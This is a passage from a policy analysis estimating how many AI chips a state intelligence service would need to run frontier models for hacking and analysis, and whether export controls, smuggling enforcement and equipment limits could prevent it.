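Huawei made about half of the chips but supplied more than three quarters of the computing power. If its share of computing power is 80 per cent in 2026, as Epoch assumes, Chinese makers will together produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents that year.

### An earlier roadmap and a longer queue

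In September 2026 Huawei moved up the launch of its 960 chips, which it had originally planned for the end of 2027. Its rotating chairman, David Wang, said the 960DT would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that the 960DT, the training version, is three quarters early, but also that Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand. An earlier launch does not give the company more memory or wafers. If each 960 needs more memory than a 950, Huawei may even make fewer chips.

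Xu Zhijun, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters that Ascend supply was far from meeting Chinese demand and urged suppliers to work faster and make more, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Huawei has no plans for a full expansion abroad, which *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) attributes to the shortage at home. Huawei has some interest in describing its chips as scarce, but other evidence supports the claim. The 910C had sold out in China by August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Quoted prices for the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Huxiu. The price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 (about $11,000), mainly because memory became more expensive.

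Wang also said that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many chips, to more than 370 customers. He did not say how many chips each one holds. If they are all CloudMatrix384s, they hold about 384,000 chips in total, or about 1,000 per customer. The central fleet has as many chips as four or five CloudMatrix384s, so an order for all of it would be larger than average but would hardly stand out.

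### The stock a state could requisition

The state can also use chips that Chinese companies already own. ChinaTalk divides China's computing power at the end of 2025 by source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| **Total in China** | **1.8 million** | |
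| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

Beijing cannot seize the rented chips, because they are in other countries and mostly belong to foreign companies or sit in jointly run data centres. That leaves 1.8 million H100-equivalents. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to sixteen-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100s, reasonably close to the 1.8 million estimate. By June 2026 the industry ministry's count had reached about 2.2 million.

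These figures understate the stock for running models. The legal imports include about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because Nvidia cut their computing speed to satisfy export controls. But Nvidia kept their memory fast, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference. China has 130 times as many H20s as there are chips in the high narrow fleet.

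The roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add a third to the mainland stock if Beijing let them in during a crisis.

### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gives about 530,000, on the central assumption that only a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handles, and gives about 700,000.

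Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch assumes smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips in 2025. The estimates are closer in number of chips, at 466,000 for Epoch and 378,000 for ChinaTalk. Both estimates could change quickly. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

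For a narrow fleet, the size of individual deals matters more than the national total. One seller told The New York Times about an order for 2,000 chips. A broker arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Either order would have been enough for the central fleet of about 1,300 H100-equivalents. The alleged Supermicro scheme involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents, over 100 times as many, though some may not have reached China.

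### The narrow fleets as a share of supply

| Supply | Low fleet (180 chips) | Central fleet (1,610) | High fleet (11,400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2026 (1.5 million) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Chips with HBM only (750,000) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 950DTs with Chinese HBM only (240,000) | 0.08% | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| US Commerce Department's figure for 2025 (200,000) | 0.09% | 0.8% | 5.7% |
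| Stock in China at the end of 2025 (1.8 million H100-equivalents) | 0.008% | 0.07% | 0.5% |

The second row leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is half as fast as the 910C's. Slower memory mainly affects output, so a planner could use 950PRs for input, which takes about a third of the chips in the central workload, and keep the scarcer chips for output.

The third row assumes that China has no foreign memory and that the state does not use the 950PR. Even then, Huawei could make the central fleet in two and a half days and the high fleet in 17 days. The Commerce Department's June 2025 figure, the lowest official or expert estimate of annual output, gives almost the same result.

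These percentages also overstate the share of production needed over the long run, because they compare a one-time purchase with a single year's production. If the chips last four years, replacing the central fleet takes about 400 chips a year.

The fleet would be hard to supply only under the most pessimistic assumptions. Running the high workloads at the lowest speeds, with spares and a backup site, would take 72,000 chips. That is 5 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output, but 30 per cent of its 950DTs with Chinese memory. The state could still build such a fleet, though the cost would be noticeable.

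### How a state gets to the front of the queue

The simplest way for the state to get chips is to order them directly. Contractors already supply the PLA with Huawei hardware, and the government has influence over the companies that Huawei depends on. SMIC receives substantial state support, according to Blablová and Rahman, and a state investment fund has put $2 billion into CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues. With that influence, the government could probably get a few thousand chips ahead of other customers without using any formal power.

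An intelligence agency could get chips less visibly through China's three large telecoms companies, which are state-owned and sell cloud computing. It could have one of them order a few extra systems as part of a normal expansion, then take over a separate, guarded section of the data centre. Beijing is also developing a National Integrated Computing Network to connect public and private clouds, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post on a company blog. The network could help the authorities find idle chips for work that isn't secret.

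Procurement rules are less useful for this purpose. Requiring public bodies to buy domestic chips ensures that suppliers adapt their products to Huawei hardware. But the requirement applies equally to provincial hospitals and intelligence units, so during a shortage it adds to the number of buyers competing for the same chips. Control over imports gives the state more leverage, because Beijing could reserve part of any future H200 shipment for its own use.

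In a crisis, the state could requisition chips that are already running. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since 2010, allows the authorities to requisition civilian equipment and premises after ordering mobilisation, but they must compensate the owners. Taking over a data centre would be faster than moving the chips. A CloudMatrix384 fills 16 racks joined by optical cables, and dismantling several of these systems could put them out of use for weeks. If the owner already runs the right model, as DeepSeek does on its own Huawei servers, the new operators would also avoid most software problems. They would still have to cut the site off from outside networks and vet the staff. The ten small separate networks in the central fleet would need ordinary eight-chip servers, which are easier to move.

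An agency that expects a crisis has good reason to buy its chips beforehand. Requisition is better suited to the wartime reserve, because chips bought for that purpose would sit mostly idle in the central fleet during peacetime.

### What the chips would otherwise do

The central fleet's hardware costs about $48 million. When chips are scarce, that price understates the cost to the country, because the same chips would otherwise serve paying customers.

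At the efficiency DeepSeek reported in February 2025, the central fleet could process about 450 billion tokens a day for the public. That is between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of China's traffic in June 2026, depending on which national total is right. Between March and June, daily use of ByteDance's Doubao models alone rose by more than that amount every day, on average. The high fleet could process 3.2 trillion tokens a day, or 0.6 to 1.8 per cent of national traffic. Losing that much public capacity might slow replies or slightly raise prices.

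Rental prices give one estimate of the value of the lost work. Northwestern Polytechnical University paid about 11 yuan an hour for each H200 it rented, and at that price 1,610 chips would earn about $22 million a year. DeepSeek's figures imply a much larger loss. It reported revenue of 117.9 yuan an hour for each 950DT at full load, which at 55 per cent utilisation would come to about $130 million a year for the central fleet. The rental price is the better measure of what the chips are worth, because DeepSeek's revenue also has to pay for its model and staff.

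A laboratory could instead use the chips for training. The central fleet has enough computing power for up to four training runs a year the size of DeepSeek's V3, though probably fewer because Huawei's chips are worse at training than at inference. Losing access to that many chips could end a project at a university or small company, while the largest developers would have to wait a little longer for their next delivery.

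Making the AI chips could leave fewer phones for buyers. Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, said that China's advanced factories could not meet the demand for both phone processors and AI chips, according to Huxiu. This seems to conflict with the 2025 forecast by Patel and colleagues that SMIC would soon have spare capacity and that memory would be the only bottleneck. If Yu is right, each Ascend 950 displaces about a dozen phone processors, given the sizes of the dies and the defect rate in the yield example. Huawei would then make about 19,000 fewer phones to supply the central fleet, or about 130,000 fewer to supply the high fleet, out of the tens of millions it sells each year.

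The government would need more chips if many agencies claimed the same priority. Twenty fleets of the central size would take 32,000 chips, about 2 per cent of Huawei's output in 2026 and 13 per cent of its 950DTs with Chinese memory. The government would then have to choose between its own agencies, and sharing one fleet would save more chips than any software improvement.

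## Whether export controls can limit so small a fleet

Huawei will make about 900 times as many chips in 2026 as the central narrow fleet contains, so it is natural to conclude that export controls cannot stop China's intelligence services from running a frontier model. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The state has the weights of a frontier model.
2. Its narrow uses need only a small fleet.
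3. Domestic factories make far more chips than that.
4. The state can get its chips ahead of other buyers.
5. The need stays small.

The first four are largely true of China today. The fifth is a forecast, and the argument is most likely to fail there.

### What Nvidia has said

Nvidia, which would gain a great deal from looser controls, has made a short version of this argument. In July 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on CNN that Washington need not worry about China's military using Nvidia's products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's Huang Says China's Military Unlikely to Use US AI Chips* (2025). "They simply can't rely on it," he said of American technology, because the supply could stop at any time. In a longer quotation published by Benzinga, he added that China already had plenty of computing capacity. A year later, an Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that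 domestic chips were "more than enough for every military use".

One of Huang's two claims, that the PLA avoids American chips, is wrong, or at least much too strong. The PLA has asked for them by name in tenders. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency also told Congress that the PLA was "aggressively" seeking them. House members questioned Huang for nearly twelve hours on 1 December 2026. He no longer offered his earlier assurances and mostly said that he did not know or did not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. Two days later, at a Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking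 Committee*).

The PLA's requests for American chips do not prove that it needs them, so the claim that it can do without them could still be true.

### Models the military did not train

McFaul and Bresnick's main reply to Huang is that chip controls can weaken a military by holding back the models it uses, even if it has plenty of chips to run them. As far as they know, commercial laboratories develop China's most capable models, and the PLA then adopts them. Many of these models, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips. If controls slow the laboratories, the military gets better models later. McFaul and Bresnick accept the claims about the fleet's size and dispute only whether the state has a frontier model to run on it.

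How much this matters depends on how far controls can slow the best laboratory. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, doubts that they can stop a single priority project. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he compares chips with factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make its flagship product, but it makes fewer products, pays more for each one and has less room to experiment. Heim was writing about training runs, which take far more chips than running a model for an intelligence service.

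Barath Harithas reaches a similar view in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. But he argued that China could reach a "critical mass" without parity, because that depends on how many chips one laboratory can bring together. He thought China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips. The central narrow fleet has a little over one per cent of the computing power of such a cluster.

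Harithas also expects this approach to fail eventually. If training one frontier model takes millions of chips by 2030, China could have ample chips to run the best model but too few to train it. Its intelligence services would then depend more on stolen weights.

For the narrow uses, guarding weights therefore limits the state more directly than guarding chips. One theft would give it a leading model, and no later export control could take that model back. Lohn wants Congress to make its help for AI companies, such as regulatory relief and financing, conditional on assurances that they can protect their technology. He also suggests that the federal cybersecurity agency might order developers to adopt security measures, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways. His testimony mentions another target for theft, the laboratories' lists of thousands of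 newly found software flaws. A thief who took one of those lists could skip the search for flaws and the chips it needs.

### How much the quality of the chips matters

Advocates of controls often point to how weak Chinese chips are. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Feith notes on the Hudson Institute's website that Huawei's 950PR still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei will reportedly make 750,000 of its newest chips this year, which according to Bresnick amount to less than one per cent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce.

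All three comparisons measure China against the United States, which is the right test for a race to train the best model or serve the most customers. A hacking unit, however, needs only enough chips to do its own work. Bresnick's figure of 750,000 chips is 466 times the central fleet of 1,610. If each chip did only a third of the assumed work, the fleet would grow to about 3,300 chips and use about twice as much electricity.

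FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that even limited sales of Nvidia's H200 would help the Chinese military, because the chip is better than anything Chinese companies can otherwise get. The brief was responding to Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, who had told Congress that only a small number of H200s had gone to China and Hong Kong. FDD is right that a small number can matter, since about 1,300 H200s would supply the whole central fleet. But if so few are enough, a control has to stop almost every shipment to have any effect, and smugglers have already brought in hundreds of thousands of chips.

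The United States also cannot easily sell chips to civilians while excluding soldiers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that exporters and officials cannot feasibly control who uses a chip after it arrives, or for what. The institute offers this as a reason to block the sales, but it is also a reason to doubt that blocking them would leave a well-connected military unit without chips, because such a unit can use whatever chips civilians already have.

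Another objection is that the three narrow uses leave out most of what the PLA wants. Bresnick lists command systems, sensor networks, targeting, drone swarms and submarine tracking, and thinks a shortage of advanced chips may limit how broadly the PLA can deploy AI across them. But he says computer vision, which many of these systems depend on, often does not need advanced chips, so he rejects the idea that stricter controls would imperil China's military AI "across the board". Controls might therefore prevent the PLA from putting a large model in every headquarters but have no effect on its signals-intelligence service.

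### Getting chips to the right unit

A state can make a project a priority and still fail to carry it out. Harithas's paper for CSIS describes how Beijing expanded its science ministry in 2018 by giving it duties from 15 other state organisations, and how the ministry then became bogged down in administrative work. In 2023 the leadership moved many of those duties to other bodies and set up a party commission above the ministry, under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. A national plan to pool computing power could go wrong in the same way.

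But the central fleet is equal to four or five CloudMatrix384 systems, which a state can buy without a national plan. The Chinese government also already decides which chips go to which kind of work. Bresnick cites reports that officials have told laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference while considering whether to allow H200s for advanced research. The government is keeping some 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong while its own companies run short, so it would probably be willing to take 1,610 chips from them.

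### How much growth the argument can survive

The table shows how the central fleet changes if its workload grows. The reserve, spares and backup site grow with the workload, while the ten separate networks and the chips for adapting the model stay the same.

| Growth in the workload | Chips in the fleet | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,610 | 0.1% |
| 10 times | 9,100 | 0.6% |
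| 100 times | 84,000 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 times | 830,000 | 55% |

The argument holds fairly comfortably if the number of chips needed rises a hundredfold, but not if it rises a thousandfold, unless production also grows. Either increase could happen sooner than it seems. China's token use rose between sixfold and seventeenfold in the year to June 2026, and the Pentagon's Maven system reached a wartime peak 45 times its earlier one. But each chip also handles more tokens each year as software improves. If the narrow uses needed ten times as many tokens each year and each chip could handle three times as many, the number of chips needed would rise 3.3 times a year. It would be a hundred times as high in just under four years and a thousand times as high in just under six.

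An intelligence service does not have to grow that fast, because it has a limited number of targets, analysts and intercepted messages. Growth is more likely to come from each task using more computation.

### Ord's analysis of stolen weights

A model often does better when it can write more before it answers, try several approaches and check its own work. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, asks what would happen to AI policy if developers got most of their future gains this way instead of from larger training runs.

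He considers a case in which training stalls at about the level of GPT-5 while the computation used for each task grows a hundredfold. A thief would save the cost of training but would still have to pay to run the model. Running it would be most of the expense for anyone serving it widely, so the stolen weights would be worth much less. Serving China's public traffic at its June 2026 level with a hundred times the computation would take 50 to 140 million H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's count of 20 million for the entire world.

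Ord adds an exception that covers intelligence work almost exactly. Someone who wants high performance on only a few tasks does not need to deploy the model at scale. His example is a person seeking information about chemical or biological weapons. The change makes more models dangerous in the hands of such a user, because a weaker model may become good enough if it runs for longer. A hacking unit is in much the same position. Even if every task in the central workload took a hundred times as much computation, the state would need 84,000 chips, which China could supply.

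The state could also concentrate its computation on a few tasks. Ord points out that an operator could multiply the computation used for a small fraction of tasks by a very large factor, such as 100,000. Searching a program for flaws once takes about 3.3 million tokens, so 100,000 times that would be 330 billion tokens, as much as the large hacking programme uses in 37 days. An intelligence service might accept that for one flaw in a system it badly wants to enter, whereas a company with a hundred million customers could not do the same for all of them.

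According to Ord, the extra computation helps most with long tasks and with tasks where a computer can verify the answer. Building an exploit is a long task, and a computer can check whether the exploit works. Much of triage consists of quick judgements about short messages, and no computer can verify a forecast of what an enemy general will do. This kind of growth is therefore most likely in cyber operations, which account for less than a third of the central workload.

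Ord's scenario has not come about so far. Developers have released much stronger models since October 2025, and in the British AI Security Institute's tests the newer ones solved more exercises with fewer output tokens. Ord also describes a process that could work against his scenario, in which a laboratory gives a model a great deal of computation, collects its best answers and trains a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by repeating such a cycle, though Ord had not yet seen a laboratory succeed with it for language models. If it works for them, the weights will contain the results of that computation, so stealing them would be worth more and running them would take fewer chips.

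### Making up for an older model

The same trade-off between computation in training and computation at use shows what a state loses if it cannot steal the newest weights. Ord cites Epoch AI research suggesting that a tenfold increase in computation at use improves a model about as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ratio, 25 times the computation at use for a tenfold gap in training, lies within that range.

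Combining that ratio with the pace of progress in training gives a rough estimate of the effect of each month of delay. According to McGuire, the computing power behind a frontier training run has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. The combined growth from computing power and better methods is 13.8 times a year, according to Epoch AI's figures in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. In the table, the low end of each range counts computing power alone and the high end counts both.

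| Age of the state's model compared with the best | Extra computation per task | Central fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 to 6 times | 3,000 to 6,000 chips |
| 12 months | 7 to 39 times | 7,000 to 33,000 chips |
| 24 months | 55 to 1,500 times | 47,000 to 1.3 million chips |

The high ends of these ranges are probably too high. Methods spread through published papers and distillation, so a laboratory that falls behind in chips doesn't fall equally far behind in methods. Still, judging by the table, McFaul and Bresnick's argument is stronger than a count of chips would suggest. Anthropic hopes that tighter controls and action against distillation could give American models a lead of 12 to 24 months. A two-year lead could raise the number of chips needed to match American performance from a few thousand to at least tens of thousands, and possibly to most of a year's production.

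A state would rarely need that many chips across all its work. If only one task in a hundred needed the best performance, even the most demanding case in the table would take about 14,000 chips. A hacking unit with an old model would still fail against some targets however many chips it had, and it could lose the chance to strike first. Anthropic argues that a government can deploy a new capability within weeks of a model's release, so a state with better models would soon have an advantage in operations.

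A successful theft of American model weights would cut the delay to almost nothing. The benefit of slowing Chinese laboratories therefore depends on how well American laboratories protect their weights.

### When defenders use more computation too

Attackers may need more tokens because defenders use more. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. The flaws that remain are presumably harder to find. Lohn hopes AI can also help with basic security, since most major intrusions have exploited lapses such as default passwords and unencrypted data. If defenders fix those lapses, the easiest attacks will stop working.

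The British test results suggest that if better defences lowered an attacker's success rate by 18 percentage points, the attacker would need about ten times as many tokens to recover the loss. Recovering 36 points would take a hundred times as many. The hacking part of the central workload would then grow from 43 chips to 430 or 4,300, before any reserve or spares. This assumes that each tenfold increase in tokens keeps adding 18 points, which would not hold against a hard enough target.

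Defenders have to spend on every system they want to protect, whereas attackers can concentrate on the few they most want to enter. But if intrusions become expensive enough, an intelligence service would do better to bribe an employee instead.

Lohn thinks it is not yet clear which side gains. If both sides kept raising their spending, export controls would matter more, because the side with more chips could keep going for longer. Heim estimated in 2025 that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. That advantage would help only if American hospitals, utilities and small companies used some of the computing power for defence.

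### What controls can still limit

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, estimates how far enforcement could reduce the number of chips available to China. In its scenario with strict limits on remote access, smuggling and H200 sales, the American lead in computing power doubles in 2027, from 6-fold to 12-fold. By 2030 the lead reaches 17-fold if China's own production grows slowly and falls to 5-fold if it grows well. Doubling the lead means roughly halving the computing power Chinese companies can use. If the stock of chips inside China also halved, the central fleet's share would rise from 0.07 to 0.14 per cent.

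Export controls can do more to limit how widely a country uses AI. Heim sees their benefit as limiting how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them. He expects the country with more chips to have more AI workers in drug discovery, logistics and research. The IAPS brief estimates that the 890,000 H200s allowed under the export cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected level for 2026. That would be a large change for Chinese industry but would make almost no difference to an intelligence service that needs the equivalent of 1,300 H100s.

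ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* criticizes the export rules for targeting training and neglecting inference, but a rule that covered every inference chip would still leave China with the roughly 1.5 million H20s it bought legally. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint and proposes several layers of control, including limits on the computing power used for training, restrictions on what users can ask a model and how often, and identity checks for cloud customers. Limits on training could slow the next Chinese model if China accepted them or suppliers could enforce them. The restrictions on users and the identity checks work only when somebody else runs the model, so they would not constrain a state that runs its own copy on its own premises.

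Bresnick calls export controls a "delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time. For the three narrow uses, that fairly describes their effect on models, but the controls do little to delay installing a fleet.

### Controls on equipment and memory

Limits on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory constrain what Chinese factories can produce, so in principle they could undermine the premise that those factories make more than enough chips. These limits have had some success. McGuire attributes SMIC's difficulty in moving beyond an older manufacturing process to American and allied limits on equipment. Anthropic wants to also restrict the servicing of machines that Chinese factories already have.

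These measures take years to work, and buyers prepare for them. Heim recounts that word of the December 2024 restrictions on memory leaked that July, which gave Chinese companies months to stockpile. The CSIS paper on DeepSeek and Huawei concludes that controls can at best slow China's efforts. It also reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies working to make China more than 70 per cent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Ren had reason to sound optimistic in front of Xi, so the 70 per cent figure is best read as a goal.

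Production would have to collapse almost completely to stop a narrow fleet. Replacing worn-out chips in the central fleet takes about 400 a year, or 0.03 per cent of what Huawei makes. Even if China never made or imported another chip and a quarter of its stock failed every year, after ten years it would still have about 100,000 H100-equivalents, almost 80 times the central fleet. By then the chips would be badly out of date, but they could still run today's models.

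Equipment controls make more sense as a precaution against growth in the workload. Suppose that by 2030 the narrow workload has grown a hundredfold and controls have cut Huawei's output to a fifth of its 2026 level. The workload would then need 84,000 chips, or 28 per cent of a year's production, and the government would have to weigh using them for hacking and planning against supplying a good part of its AI industry.

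Tighter controls might also push China to build its own chips faster. Experts quoted in *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), an AFP article in Deccan Chronicle, say the restrictions hurt in the short term and add to Beijing's incentive. Bresnick thinks the extra incentive is small, because Beijing decided more than a decade ago to end its dependence and already assumes Washington could cut it off at any time. His view is more persuasive, because Beijing has been holding back H200s that Washington was willing to sell.

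### Russia, Iran and North Korea

A state that cannot make AI chips has to import even the smallest fleet or rent it in a foreign data centre, so export controls have a much better chance of stopping it than a state that makes its own. Russia, Iran and North Korea are all in this position, though they can download the weights of Chinese open models for free.

The low fleet has 180 chips, which fit in 23 ordinary servers and cost about $5.4 million at $30,000 a chip. Brokers in China have handled single orders more than ten times that size. If officials stopped half of all shipments, the buyer would have to order about 360 chips to receive 180, for about $11 million, which any of the three governments could afford. Their greater difficulty would be having no other supply. A seizure that Chinese buyers would hardly notice could deprive North Korea of a year's supply, and every failed chip would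 have to be replaced with another smuggled one. After the air war of 2026, Iran would probably also want to keep its servers underground.

China could supply the chips itself. Heim argues that China's shortage limits its ability to export them, and McGuire found no evidence of a large AI cluster abroad that a Chinese company owned and ran. McGuire notes that the 35,000 Nvidia GB300s planned for the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei would make that year. His count of Huawei's chips was probably too low, but China clearly could not match many such deals. The shortage hardly matters for a narrow fleet, however, because Huawei makes 180 chips in about an hour. Whether Russia or Iran gets them depends on whether Beijing wants to sell.

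Renting a fleet this small is hard to prevent. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 applies to customers from all three states, but only above about 760 H100s. The low fleet, equivalent to about 140 H100s, falls below that threshold, and the central fleet, at 1,300, would too if the customer split it between two unconnected sites. Other sanctions may still forbid the rental. Ord expects export controls and data-centre monitoring to become less effective as many small sites become able to supply inference.

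Rented chips also leave the operator open to discovery, as happened to the Chinese group that used Anthropic's models.

A state that failed to get 180 chips could still make do with fewer. If it smuggled in a single eight-chip server, it could run DeepSeek-V4-Flash and give a handful of hackers or analysts a capable, if slightly old, model.
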